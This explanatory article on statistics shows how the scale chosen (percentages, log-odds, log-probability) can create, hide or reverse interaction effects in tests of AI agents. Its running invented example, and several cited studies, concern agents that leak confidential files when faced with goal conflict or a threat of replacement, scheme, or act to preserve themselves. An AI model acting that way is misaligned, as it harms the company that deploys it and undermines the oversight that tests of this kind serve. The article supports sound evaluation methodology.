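# How the measurement scale creates and removes interaction effects in AI model failure rates

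## What an interaction is, and why it depends on the scale

In statistics, two conditions interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other, so their combined effect is not the sum of their separate effects. Agricultural researchers developed methods for studying interactions in field trials, clinical researchers adopted them, and people who test large language models now use them too. They vary several features of a prompt or a simulated workplace at once and count how often the model misbehaves. They often attribute failures to a combination of conditions. Whether the data contain such an interaction can depend on the scale used to express the failure rate. The same results may show a large interaction in percentages and none in log-odds, a transformation of the percentage that statisticians commonly use for yes-or-no outcomes.

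### Two factors, four cells

A factorial experiment varies two or more conditions together. Each condition is a factor, each of its settings is a level, and each combination of levels is a cell. In an invented example, an experimenter tests an AI agent, a language model that reads email and calls software tools for a company. One factor is goal conflict, or whether the agent's instructions contain a goal that clashes with the company's plans. The other is a threat of replacement, or whether the mailbox holds a message announcing that another system will take over the agent's work. Two factors with two levels each make four cells. The experimenter runs the agent many times in each cell and records the failure rate, which is the share of runs in which the agent takes the unwanted action, such as leaking a confidential file.

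| | No threat of replacement | Threat of replacement |
|---|---|---|
| No goal conflict | p00 = 4% | p01 = 40% |
| Goal conflict | p10 = 20% | p11 = 80% |

Without the threat, goal conflict raises the failure rate from 4% to 20%, which is 16 percentage points. With the threat in place it raises the rate from 40% to 80%, which is 40 points. The interaction contrast is the difference between these two effects:

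(p11 − p01) − (p10 − p00) = p11 − p10 − p01 + p00 = 24 points.

Calculating the contrast from the threat's effect gives the same 24 points, because the threat adds 36 points without a goal conflict and 60 points with one. If the two effects were additive, the rate with both present would be 56% and the contrast would be zero.

Some published interaction coefficients are fractions of this contrast. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues, 2026) traces the definition to the statistician Frank Yates, who in the 1930s halved the difference to estimate interactions and main effects with equal precision. (A main effect is the effect of one factor averaged over the levels of the others.) A regression that codes the two levels of each factor as −1 and +1 returns a quarter of the contrast, while one that codes them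 as 0 and 1 returns the full contrast. Two papers can therefore report coefficients that differ by a factor of four for identical data.

Real tests are usually bigger than the invented one. *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios for studying scheming, an agent's covert pursuit of misaligned goals. The scenarios vary whether the agent has a long-term goal beyond its task, whether it is under pressure (for instance, a warning that it will be decommissioned and replaced if it makes no progress), how detailed a hint it receives, and how much of its work somebody monitors. Hints and monitoring have three levels each. If pressure is either on or off, crossing all four factors gives 36 cells.

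### Interaction order

Suppose the invented test gains a third factor, whether anyone monitors the agent. There are now eight cells and two separate contrasts between goal conflict and threat, one with monitoring and one without. The three-factor interaction is the difference between those two contrasts:

p111 − p110 − p101 − p011 + p100 + p010 + p001 − p000.

The three-factor interaction is zero when monitoring leaves the two-factor contrast unchanged. The order of an interaction is the number of factors in it, and "high-order" means three or more. Yates counted one lower, so his "first-order" interaction involves two factors, which matters when comparing older texts with newer ones.

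The number of possible interactions grows quickly with the number of factors. Six two-level factors allow 15 interactions between two factors and 42 among three or more, and few experimenters estimate them all. For example, the regression in *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (2026) has five two-level factors, which are a system objective and four features of the attack. It includes a product term for the system objective and each attack feature, but none for any pair of attack features. Two attack features could therefore interact in those data without any coefficient showing it.

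### Probability, log-odds and token log-probability

Work on language models often uses three scales. The first is probability, which runs from 0 to 1 and is estimated by a failure rate. The odds are the probability of failure, p, divided by the probability of no failure, or p/(1 − p). The log-odds, or logit, are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are zero when the probability is 50% and have no upper or lower limit.

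A language model writes text in tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each step it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The token log-probability is the logarithm of the probability assigned to a particular token, or the sum of these logarithms over a whole answer. It is never above zero.

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 | −4.61 |
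| 5% | 1 to 19 | −2.94 | −3.00 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | −0.69 |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | +2.94 | −0.05 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | +4.60 | −0.01 |

An increase from 1% to 5% is 4 percentage points, or 1.65 units of log-odds. An increase from 50% to 54% is also 4 points, but only 0.16 units of log-odds. Near zero, the log-odds and log-probability columns are almost equal, because 1 − p is close to one and dividing by it changes little. Near 100% they differ much more. From 95% to 99%, the log-odds rise by 1.65 while the log-probability rises by only 0.04.

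A tester with access to a model's internal scores can read log-odds directly. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) give the model a choice between two one-token answers, one for the harmful action and one for refusal, and subtract the refusal token's score from the harmful token's score. The result is the log-odds of harm over refusal, ignoring all other tokens. They call this the logit view. In their sampling view, which is more familiar, they let the model respond freely many times and count the harmful responses.

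The table shows the four invented cells on all three scales. In the last row, the failure is assumed to be emitting one particular token, so the failure rate equals that token's probability.

| Scale | Neither | Goal conflict only | Threat only | Both | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 | +0.24 |
| Log-odds | −3.18 | −1.39 | −0.41 | +1.39 | 0 |
| Log-probability | −3.22 | −1.61 | −0.92 | −0.22 | −0.92 |

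Every row describes the same agent, and only the scale differs. On the rate scale, the two pressures together increase failure by more than the sum of their separate effects. In log-odds, their effects add exactly, because goal conflict multiplies the odds of failure by 6 and the threat multiplies them by 16, whatever the level of the other factor. In log-probability, their combined effect is smaller than the sum, so they seem to weaken each other.

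The sign of the interaction can also differ between rates and log-odds. If the last cell had been 70% instead of 80%, the contrast would be +14 percentage points in rates and −0.54 in log-odds. With the same data, an analyst using rates could report that the pressures amplify each other, while one using log-odds could report that they dampen each other.

### Order and distance

Each row of that table is a strictly increasing rescaling of the others, meaning that larger values stay larger. Log-odds and log-probability are both strictly increasing rescalings of probability. Such a rescaling keeps the order of the cells, so "both pressures" is the worst cell in every row and "neither" is the best. A straight-line rescaling, such as the change from proportions to percentages, also keeps the relative sizes of the gaps between cells, but a curved one stretches some gaps more than others. An interaction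 means that the gap between two cells differs from the gap between two others, so a curved rescaling can create, remove or reverse one.

*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) illustrates the dependence on scale with a driving example that it credits to the psychologist Geoff Loftus. A driver has 100 km to cover. Going from 40 to 50 km/h cuts the trip from 150 to 120 minutes, a saving of 30 minutes, while going from 60 to 70 km/h cuts it from 100 to about 86 minutes, a saving of only about 14. Measured in km/h, the two increases are equal, so the starting speed and the increase do not interact. Measured in minutes, they do interact, with a contrast of about 16 minutes. (Trip time falls as speed rises, so the strictly increasing version of this scale is time saved.) Speed and trip time are both valid measurements of the same drive, so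 whether the extra 10 km/h matters more at low speed depends on which measurement is meant.

Rescaling can remove some interactions, but an interaction is non-removable if the ordering of the cells contradicts additivity on every order-preserving scale.

### Three questions behind one word

When a paper says that two conditions interact, it may be answering any of three questions.

An interaction can mean that a fitted model needs a product term, which multiplies two factors together and so lets the effect of one vary with the other. Whether the model needs one depends on the dataset and the scale. Ding (2024), in *Linear Model and Extensions*, simulates 1,000 observations in which two variables add up to the logarithm of an outcome. A regression for the logarithm gives a product-term coefficient close to zero (−0.018, p = 0.57), while a regression for the untransformed outcome gives one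 of 7.38, more than eleven times its standard error.

Whether two factors interact can also vary from one language model to another. *The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict* (2026) crosses two cues, occupation and documentation, and fits a separate logistic regression (a regression on the log-odds scale) to each of six models. The product term is clearly positive for Claude and clearly negative for Llama, while the results for Qwen, GPT and Grok are consistent with additive effects. For Claude, additive effects would give a rate of 0.148 in a cell where the observed rate was 0.695. In log-odds these are −1.75 and +0.82, and the difference, 2.57, is the coefficient of the product term. Gemini produced the same outcome in every run of all four cells, so its data have no variation for a regression to fit.

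A different question is whether the effects combine non-additively inside the system, in the latent tendency, an unobserved quantity that is supposed to drive the failure rate. Wagenmakers and colleagues describe the same situation in psychology, where researchers count recalled words to learn about the information stored in memory but rarely know the curve that connects the two. An interaction in the failure rate is weak evidence about how effects combine in the underlying tendency, because effects that simply add there will produce an interaction when a curve converts the tendency into a failure rate. For example, the invented agent's 24-point interaction appears when two effects that add in log-odds are converted into percentages.

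Jaipersaud and Creager report a real case that is at least close to this. They paired 14 goals with 18 harms, asked Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct whether it would commit each harm to preserve each goal, and predicted the log-odds from separate scores for the importance of the goal and the severity of the harm. An additive formula explained 56% of the variation in conflicts held out from the fit, and adding a product term raised that only to 59%. In a follow-up in which the model went on to act by calling a tool, the harmful-action rate was near zero in 62 of the 252 conflicts and near one in 135. A more important goal can hardly change the rate at either extreme but can change it a good deal in between. Effects that are nearly additive in log-odds would therefore look like an interaction to anyone who examined only the rates. This is one model on one set of prompts, and the additive formula leaves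 much of the variation unexplained, but the result is reason enough not to treat a product term in rates as a fact about the model's internals.

Most readers probably want to know whether the failure requires several conditions at once (a conjunction). In the invented example it does not, despite the large interaction in rates. The agent leaks the file in 40% of runs under the threat alone and in 20% under goal conflict alone, so neither pressure is safe by itself. A company that expects both pressures in deployment still has good reason to care about the 24 extra failures per hundred runs, because the harm depends on how many leaks occur, not on the log-odds.

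### What a tester does differently

A tester's beliefs about interactions determine which cells to test. If the effects of single pressures add up, six pressures need only seven cells, a baseline and one for each pressure. If failures depend on particular combinations, the tester has to cover up to 64. Medicine has faced the same choice for decades, as Walwyn and colleagues recount. In 1978 Richard Peto promoted factorial trials as "two independent answers for the price of one", assuming that the treatments do not interact. The ISIS-2 trial used that assumption to assess both streptokinase and aspirin with all of its 17,187 heart-attack patients. In the older tradition of R. A. Fisher and Yates, however, experimenters ran factorial experiments because they seldom knew in advance that effects were independent.

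An experiment can leave out some combinations, but it then can't separate some of the effects. ENACT, an experiment on feedback to hospital staff, tested six modifications in 32 of the 64 combinations. As a result, each three-way interaction shared its estimate with another three-way interaction, and the data could not separate the two. Interactions are also hard to estimate precisely. Ding points out that the variance of a two-factor contrast is the sum of the variances from all four cells, so one cell with few runs can make the whole estimate imprecise. With 100 runs in each cell of the invented test, the 24-point contrast has a standard error of about 8 points.

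The scale matters most when failures are rare. Suppose an agent fails once in 10,000 runs at baseline, and each of three pressures multiplies the odds of failure by 20. One pressure alone gives a failure rate of about 0.2%, two give about 3.8%, and all three give about 44%. A tester with 100 runs per cell will most likely see no failures in any given single-pressure cell, a handful in each two-pressure cell, and more than forty in the cell with all three. The failure looks as if it needs all three pressures at once, and the three-factor contrast in rates is about 33 percentage points, but in log-odds there is no interaction of any order.

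A tester who takes the table at face value will dismiss the single pressures as harmless and look for other combinations. One who suspects that pressures add up in log-odds will run thousands of tests with each pressure alone, where 5,000 runs yield about ten failures, and use the results to forecast the failure rate for the combination. Adding the pressures' effects on the failure rate gives a forecast of about 0.6% for all three together, while adding their effects on the log-odds gives 44%. As a remedy, removing any one pressure would return the agent to its baseline failure rate if the failure required all three, but if the pressures add in log-odds, it would leave a rate of 3.8%, nearly 400 times the baseline.

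## Choosing the scale before looking at the data

An experimenter who says that two conditions do more together than separately needs a prediction of what they would do together without an interaction. That prediction depends on the scale. In another invented test of the email agent, failures are rarer than before:

| | No threat of replacement | Threat of replacement |
|---|---|---|
| No goal conflict | 1% | 5% |
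| Goal conflict | 5% | 15% |

Once the experimenter has chosen a scale, the first three cells determine what "no interaction" means for the fourth.

### Four predictions for the last cell

Each factor alone raises the failure rate by 4 percentage points from a baseline of 1%, so if the effects add, the rate with both factors should be 1 + 4 + 4 = 9%.

A second possibility is that the factors' effects add on the scale of log(1 − p), where 1 − p is the share of runs without a failure. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the shares, so each factor multiplies the share of runs without a failure by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. The last cell should then have 0.99 × 0.96 × 0.96 = 91.2% of runs without a failure and 8.8% with one.

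If the effects add on the log-odds scale, each factor multiplies the odds of failure. The odds are 1 to 99 at baseline and 1 to 19 with either factor alone, so the multiplier is 99/19, or 5.21. Applying it twice to the baseline odds gives odds of 0.274, which is a failure rate of 0.274/1.274, or 21.5%.

If log-probabilities add, each factor multiplies the failure rate by 5, and the last cell should be 25%.

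| What adds | Prediction for the last cell | Contrast if the cell is 15% | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 9.0% | +6 points | synergy |
| log(1 − p), with the sign reversed | 8.8% | +0.07 | synergy |
| Log-odds | 21.5% | −0.44 | antagonism |
| Log-probability | 25.0% | −0.51 | antagonism |

Synergy here means more failures than predicted, and antagonism means fewer. The observed 15% counts as synergy on two scales and antagonism on the other two, as would any result between 9% and 21.5%.

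More data will not settle the disagreement. *The Problem with Interactions* (Grossmann, 2025) works through a similar table in which three cells have success rates of 60%, 30% and 80%. The fourth cell should be 50% if rates add, 40% if log-probabilities add and 53.3% if log-odds add. Grossmann points out that, with a large enough sample, a null effect in one model is a true effect in another.

The 8.8% and 25% predictions both come from multiplying ratios, the first using clean runs and the second using failures. Two teams that work with ratios can therefore disagree about the same agent if one reports tasks solved and the other reports tasks failed. Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, trace this problem to a 1958 article by Sheps, who asked whether to count failures or successes and whether to compare them in relative or absolute terms. Differences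 in rates or log-odds avoid the problem, since relabelling failures as successes only reverses their sign.

### Processes that would make effects add

One reason to prefer a scale is a belief about the process that produces the failures. Each of the four predictions is exactly right for some such process.

Failure rates add when the two factors cause failures in different scenarios. Suppose the test has 100 scenarios and the agent always behaves the same way in a given scenario under the same conditions. It leaks the file in one scenario whatever the conditions, in four others only when there is a goal conflict, and in a different four only under threat. With both factors present, it leaks in all nine. The rates add because no scenario responds to both factors, which is a strict requirement.

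Now suppose that each pressure gives the agent an extra chance of about 4% to fail in every run, independently of the other. Both chances come up in a few runs, but a run can fail only once, so the total failure rate is 8.8% instead of 9%. Colnet and colleagues study a model of this kind for harmful treatments, inspired by Russian roulette. The treatment cannot kill someone who would have died anyway, so it multiplies the survival rate by a constant, while the percentage points it adds to the death rate depend on the baseline. At low failure rates, the distinction from separate triggers hardly matters, and it would take more than 300,000 runs per cell to tell 8.8% from 9% with any confidence. It matters much more at high rates. If the baseline is zero and each pressure alone causes failure in 40% of runs, the combined failure rate is 80% with separate triggers and 64% with independent chances.

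The effects of two factors add on the log-probability scale when failure requires a chain of steps and each factor affects a different step. Suppose the agent must first think of leaking the file and then go through with it. If each step has a 10% chance at baseline, the failure rate is 1%. Goal conflict raises the chance of the first step to 50%, and the threat raises the chance of the second to 50%. Either factor alone gives a failure rate of 5%, and both together give 25%.

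Protective factors may follow this pattern too. In a medical example that Colnet and colleagues use, treatment for high blood pressure multiplied patients' risk of stroke by 0.6, whether their baseline risk was low (about 15 strokes per 1,000) or much higher (about 200 per 1,000). A drug would have this effect if it blocked a step necessary for a stroke 40% of the time. Colnet and colleagues conclude that, under the Russian roulette model, the natural measure is the ratio of failure rates for a beneficial treatment and the ratio of survival rates for a harmful one. An experiment that crosses a pressure with a safety instruction combines a harmful factor with a beneficial one, so a single scale may not suit both.

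When evidence accumulates toward a noisy threshold, each condition adds a fixed amount to the agent's latent tendency to fail, random noise varies from run to run, and the agent fails whenever the total exceeds the threshold. If the noise follows the logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped with slightly heavy tails, effects add in log-odds. If it follows the normal distribution, effects add on the probit scale, and the prediction for the last cell falls from 21.5% to 16.8%. In Grossmann's table, where the rates are closer to 50%, the two predictions differ by less than a point (53.3% against 52.5%). For rare failures, believing in a noisy threshold is not enough to justify log-odds in particular.

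*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, by Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), provides some evidence for an additive process of this kind in language models. They combined two ways of making a model adopt a persona, such as a psychopathic one. They put up to 128 example answers in the prompt, and they steered the model by adding a vector to its internal activations. In Bayesian statistics, the log-odds of a hypothesis after seeing evidence equal the prior log-odds plus a term for the strength of the evidence. Their theory is that the examples supply evidence and steering changes the prior log-odds, so the two effects should add in log-odds. They fitted this additive model to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used it to predict yes-or-no answers at steering strengths left out of the fit. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities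 averaged 0.98 over five personas.

That result supports the log-odds scale, but it concerns an unusual pair of factors. A correlation across a range from nearly 0 to nearly 1 can also be very high even when individual cells are off by several points. And two pieces of evidence add in log-odds only if they are independent of each other given whether the hypothesis is true. A goal conflict and a threat of replacement in the same mailbox may not be independent in this way. If both suggest to the model that it is in a story about a rebellious AI, the second will add less than the first. In the invented table, the first pressure multiplies the odds of failure by 5.21 and the second by only 3.35, which is the pattern partly redundant evidence would produce.

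Several other processes would also give a rate close to 15%, including a threshold with nearly normal noise, or separate triggers plus six scenarios in which the agent leaks only under both pressures. Someone who knows the process can derive the scale from it, but the four numbers are not enough to identify the process.

### Scales chosen by default

Many researchers use whichever scale their software or field provides. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, cite a review of 75 studies from leading epidemiology journals. About 61% examined interaction or a similar question, but only one reported a measure on the additive scale. VanderWeele and Knol attribute this to convenience, because standard logistic regression programs print the multiplicative measure automatically.

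Research on language models has its own default scales. In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues varied output format, persona and urgency in prompts for 164 programming problems. They define "no interaction" as effects that add in percentage points, without arguing for that choice. They found the largest interaction in GPT-4o-mini, which solved 73.8% of the problems with a plain prompt and 79.3% when asked for JSON, a structured data format. Their published predictions imply about 71% for an expert persona alone and 82% for moderate urgency alone. Adding the three effects in percentage points predicts 85.4% for the combination, but the model solved 73.2%.

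It turns out that the missing argument makes little difference here. The same figures predict 84.8% if log-odds add, 84.7% if failure rates multiply and 85.5% if success rates multiply. The shortfall is 11 or 12 points on every scale. When effects are modest and the rates stay within a fairly narrow range, the scales nearly agree, and anyone can check this in a few minutes. (What Jadhav and colleagues call a three-way interaction is the whole shortfall from the three separate effects. It includes any interactions between pairs, so it is not the three-factor contrast defined earlier.)

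*LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) is more explicit about its choice of scale. It studies whether models treat people with two marginalised identities differently from what each identity alone would predict. It notes that the field has no agreed baseline for that prediction and adopts the additive scale as a working definition. Many earlier audits flagged a combination if it fared worse than each identity alone. Applied to the email agent, that rule would flag any rate above 5% in the last cell, including all four no-interaction predictions.

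To test how often the old rule goes wrong, Rahul and colleagues built 150 synthetic datasets without interactions. With a test that shuffles the identity labels, the old rule flagged 66 of 738 subgroups on average, while their additive method flagged 0.09. This is convincing evidence that the old rule fails, but weaker evidence that the additive scale is the right one, because the synthetic effects were built to be additive. When the researchers rounded the simulated answers to the fixed steps of a questionnaire, the rounding created interactions.

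### The case for log-odds

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) make the clearest argument for log-odds in tests of misbehaving agents. Their UK AI Security Institute paper, *Propensity Inference*, measures how 12 features of an agent's surroundings affect unsanctioned behaviour. Rises from 1% to 5% and from 50% to 54% are both 4 percentage points, but they consider the first much more significant in relative terms. Rises from 1% to 2%, 5% to 10%, 33% to 50% and 96% to 98% all roughly double the odds, so they are about the same size on the log-odds scale, which the researchers regard as a desirable property.

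The first comparison is a good reason to be dissatisfied with percentage points, but it doesn't single out log-odds. The ratio of failure rates also separates the two changes, since one multiplies the rate by 5 and the other by 1.08. The example therefore doesn't settle whether to expect 21.5% (log-odds) or 25% (ratio) in the last cell. The change from 96% to 98% distinguishes the two scales. The failure rate barely grows in relative terms, but the share of clean runs halves, and log-odds treat this as about the same size as a doubling of failures from 1% to 2%. Whether two changes count as the same size depends on what the experimenter wants to know. For a company that expects 10,000 runs, the changes from 1% to 5% and from 50% to 54% both mean 400 more failures.

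Järviniemi and colleagues also have a stronger argument for using log-odds. They use visible failure rates only to infer latent properties, such as a propensity for self-preservation. They had to adjust their test environments until unsanctioned behaviour appeared at all, so the absolute rates partly reflect those adjustments. If an adjustment moves the latent tendency by a constant amount, a factor's effect in log-odds stays the same while its effect in percentage points changes. Comparing 23 models with very different baselines, as they did, requires some property like this.

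But their main regression assumes that the effects of the factors add in log-odds and does not test this. It gives every combination of model and environment its own baseline and sums the factors' effects, with no product terms. A scale can be good for expressing the size of one effect even if two effects do not add on it.

In medicine, there is some evidence that effects measured as ratios vary less than effects measured as differences. VanderWeele and Knol cite a study of 125 meta-analyses. At the same significance threshold, effects varied between the combined studies in 47% of the meta-analyses when measured as risk differences and in 35% when measured as odds ratios. They caution that the gap could reflect lower statistical power on the ratio scale.

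Pooling scenarios can also create an interaction in log-odds that is absent from every individual scenario. Suppose that the agent never leaks the file in three-quarters of the scenarios, and that its failure rates in the remaining quarter are 4%, 20%, 20% and 60%. In those susceptible scenarios each pressure multiplies the odds by exactly 6, so there is no interaction in log-odds. Averaged over all scenarios, the rates are 1%, 5%, 5% and 15%, the same as in the invented table, and they show antagonism in log-odds. On the rate scale, the contrast is 24 points in the susceptible quarter and zero elsewhere, which averages to 6 points, the same as the pooled contrast. Colnet and colleagues call a measure collapsible if the population's effect is a weighted average of the effects in its subgroups. The risk difference is collapsible, but the odds ratio is not. Anyone who uses log-odds should therefore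 give each scenario its own baseline in the analysis instead of calculating one contrast from the totals.

### The case for rates

Epidemiologists have long argued for the additive scale when a decision concerns the number of people harmed. Berrington de González and Cox (2007) note in *Interpretation of Interaction* that effects on the probability scale translate directly into differences in the number of individuals at risk.

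VanderWeele and Knol show what can go wrong when the scale isn't chosen in advance. A drug raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in one group of patients and from 4% to 10% in another. It multiplies the rate by 2.5 in both groups, so there is no interaction on the ratio scale. Yet 100 doses would cure three extra people in the first group and six in the second. If the drug raised the second group's rate to 9% instead of 10%, the ratio would be larger in the first group (2.5 against 2.25), but 100 doses would still cure more extra people in the second (five against three).

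They find the same reversal in real data on lung cancer. The risk was 0.11% for people with neither exposure, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.5% with both. Asbestos multiplied the risk by 6.1 among non-smokers and by 4.7 among smokers, which is antagonism on the ratio scale. In absolute terms, asbestos was associated with 56 extra cases per 10,000 non-smokers and 355 per 10,000 smokers. Officials who can clear asbestos from only some homes should therefore start with smokers' homes.

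The company that owns the email agent faces the same choice. Suppose it can filter out threats of replacement in only one of two departments. In the department that gives the agent conflicting goals, filtering cuts the failure rate from 15% to 5%, preventing 10 failures per 100 runs. In the other, it cuts the rate from 5% to 1%, preventing 4 per 100. The odds ratios are 3.35 and 5.21, so a manager who ranked the departments by odds ratio would choose the second and prevent 6 fewer failures per 100 runs.

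The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman defended the additive scale partly on other grounds. Thompson and Zhao (2020), in *Choosing Statistical Models to Assess Biological Interaction*, quote him on evaluating interaction as a departure from additive effects. They also quote the STROBE statement, a 2007 guideline for reporting observational studies, which describes a consensus that the additive scale is more appropriate for public health and clinical decisions. Whitcomb and Naimi (2023) list the practical reason for the additive scale along with biological ones, such as its fit with the sufficient-cause model, a theory of causes that act only in combination. The biological argument needs assumptions about how causes work, which the practical argument about counting cases does not.

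The additive scale doesn't make two datasets on the same question agree either. Berrington de González and Cox discuss a Swedish study of smoking and asbestos in which smoking alone multiplied the risk of lung cancer by 21.7, asbestos alone by 10.2 and both together by 43.1. Additive effects would give 30.9 and multiplicative effects 221.3. The departure from additivity was not statistically significant, so they conclude that the data do not call for a special effort to help asbestos workers stop smoking. They are more cautious about the mechanism, because biological information that favours one scale is rarely available, and without it the data cannot distinguish additive effects from a negative interaction on the multiplicative scale.

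For AI testing, the main weakness of the argument from numbers is that failure counts from a test may not apply to deployment. A contrast of 6 points measures the extra failures in the test, but not those in deployment if the experimenters designed the test to provoke failures. Suppose the baseline in deployment is 0.1% instead of 1%. If the effects carry over in percentage points, the combination will fail in 14.1% of runs. If they carry over as odds ratios, it will fail in 1.7%. The data in the table are no basis for preferring either forecast. There are also theoretical arguments on both sides. Colnet and colleagues show that applying a trial's results to a new population generally requires adjusting for fewer variables with risk differences than with other measures, but researchers must still know which variables change the effect.

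The two camps are mostly answering different questions. Someone deciding where to install a safeguard should use rates, preferably with a baseline from deployment. Someone asking whether a threat shifts the agent's latent tendency by the same amount with and without a goal conflict should use log-odds, and check that a probit model gives a similar answer. Someone asking whether two pressures act as independent chances to fail should compare the failure rate under both pressures with 8.8%, and someone asking whether they act on successive steps should compare it with 25%. In all these cases readers should be able to interpret the scale, and Berrington de González and Cox warn against removing an interaction by moving to a scale that nobody understands.

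### Fixing the choice in advance

Before seeing any results, the experimenter should write a plan that states the question, the scale and the formula for the last cell. The plan should also state whether the analysis counts failures or successes, and whether it pools scenarios or gives each its own baseline. Järviniemi and colleagues registered their research questions and analysis before reporting results. Registration is the most reliable way to show that the choice came first.

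Choosing one scale in advance is compatible with VanderWeele and Knol's advice to report both additive and multiplicative measures. Researchers name one scale for the main claim in the plan, then report the rate and number of runs for every cell so that readers can calculate the interaction on other scales. If the scales lead to different conclusions, researchers should say so next to the claim.

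An analyst who doesn't choose a scale in advance can almost always find an interaction. VanderWeele and Knol point out that if two factors both affect the outcome, there must be an interaction on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale, or both. A reported interaction may therefore mean only that both factors affect the outcome and that the analyst tried more than one scale.

In the invented table, with 1,000 runs in each cell, the contrast in rates is 6 points with a standard error of 1.5, which is strong evidence of synergy. The contrast in log-odds is −0.44 with a standard error of 0.39, which most papers would report as no significant interaction. With 10,000 runs per cell, the standard error in log-odds falls to 0.12 and the antagonism also becomes significant. An analyst who chooses the scale after seeing those results can support either synergy or antagonism with a significance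 test.

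## Recognising ceiling and floor effects

A failure rate cannot fall below 0% or rise above 100%. As the rate nears either limit, the same pressure on the agent changes it less. This compression can create an interaction in rates, hide one or reverse its sign. Converting rates to log-odds corrects for the compression only if the real limits are 0% and 100%.

### How the limits compress effects

Suppose that a threat of replacement always adds 2 to the log-odds that the email agent fails.

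| Log-odds without the threat | Rate without the threat | Rate with the threat | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 4.7% | 26.9% | +22 |
| 0 | 50% | 88.1% | +38 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 99.3% | +4 |

Now suppose that goal conflict adds 3, which moves the agent down one row. An agent that starts in the first row fails in 4.7% of runs with neither pressure, 26.9% with the threat, 50% with goal conflict and 88.1% with both. The contrast is +16 points, so the pressures seem to amplify each other. For an agent that starts in the second row, the rates in the same order are 50%, 88.1%, 95.3% and 99.3%. The contrast is −34 points, so goal conflict seems to remove most of the threat's effect. The latent effects are the same in both cases, and they add exactly.

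Compression can also hide an interaction in the latent tendency. Suppose an agent fails 50% of the time with no pressure, 70% and 75% with each pressure alone, and 95% with both. The effects add exactly in percentage points, but the interaction contrast in log-odds is +1.0. Closer to the ceiling, even a large latent interaction is very hard to detect. If the agent starts at 95.3% and each pressure adds 2 to the log-odds, the failure rate under both pressures is 99.91% with no latent interaction and 99.995% with an interaction of +3. A tester would have to distinguish one clean run in 1,100 from one in 22,000.

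A saturated cell also looks better measured than it is. With 200 runs, a rate of 99.3% has a standard error of 0.6 points, compared with 3.5 points for a rate of 50%. In log-odds the order reverses, with standard errors of 0.87 and 0.14. *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor* reports a simulation in which, as more values pile up at a limit, the measured difference between two groups shrinks towards zero and its confidence interval narrows. Groups that differ can therefore pass tests of equivalence. A logit transformation of the scores did not help. Someone who reports that a threat "has no effect" on an agent that already fails in 99% of runs may be missing a real effect for the same reason.

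*Precise Answers to Vague Questions* (Rohrer and Arslan, 2021) gives a simulated example from psychology. A mentoring programme cuts the share of employees who quit from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote staff and from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site staff. In percentage points, the programme is about four times as effective for on-site staff (13.9 against 3.4). In log-odds, it is more effective for remote staff (−1.46 against −0.59). The floor explains much of the difference between the two scales, since even preventing every remote resignation would have lowered the remote rate by only 4.5 points.

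They treat floor and ceiling effects on rating scales as a special case because the measurement itself is faulty. In another of their simulations, a predictor has the same slope in two groups. When they record every score above a maximum as that maximum, the slope in the higher-scoring group flattens and a regression finds an interaction. The interaction disappears if the regression treats scores at the maximum as censored, meaning that the true score could be that high or higher. Converting the scores to a few fixed answer options also creates an interaction, which a regression designed for ordered categories removes. The problem gets worse as the main effect of the grouping factor grows, because more of one group's scores then reach the limit.

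Rahul and colleagues measured how often such artefacts cause false positives in a significance test. They aimed for false positives in at most 5% of their synthetic datasets. When answers were rounded to questionnaire steps, their own additive method produced at least one false positive in 20% of datasets, and every other published method they tried did so in at least 73%.

An analyst can recognise compression by its direction, because it makes an effect smaller where the rate is closer to 0% or 100%. If a threat's effect shrinks as the starting rate rises from 50% towards 100%, that is the pattern the logistic curve alone would produce. If the effect grows instead, compression can't be the reason. If every cell is fairly close to 50%, compression is hardly a concern, because the curve is almost straight there and, as Rohrer and Arslan note, rates and log-odds lead to the same conclusion.

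### Floors above zero and ceilings below 100%

On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that knows nothing still scores about 25%. Suppose that two factors, such as a worked example in the prompt and more time to reason, each add 2 to the latent log-odds of knowing an answer. The latent values in the four cells are −2, 0, 0 and 2, so the model knows 11.9%, 50%, 50% and 88.1% of the answers. It guesses the rest and gets a quarter of them right, which gives these accuracies:

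| | Neither | First factor | Second factor | Both | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent value | −2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 33.9% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 91.1% | 0 |
| Log-odds of accuracy | −0.67 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 2.32 | +0.63 |

The log-odds interaction of +0.63 comes entirely from guessing, which distorts the cells unequally. About 65% of the correct answers in the first cell are lucky guesses, compared with 3% in the last. With 1,000 questions in each cell, the interaction would have a standard error of 0.16, so it would be highly statistically significant. The contrast in percentage points is zero only because the latent values are symmetrical around zero.

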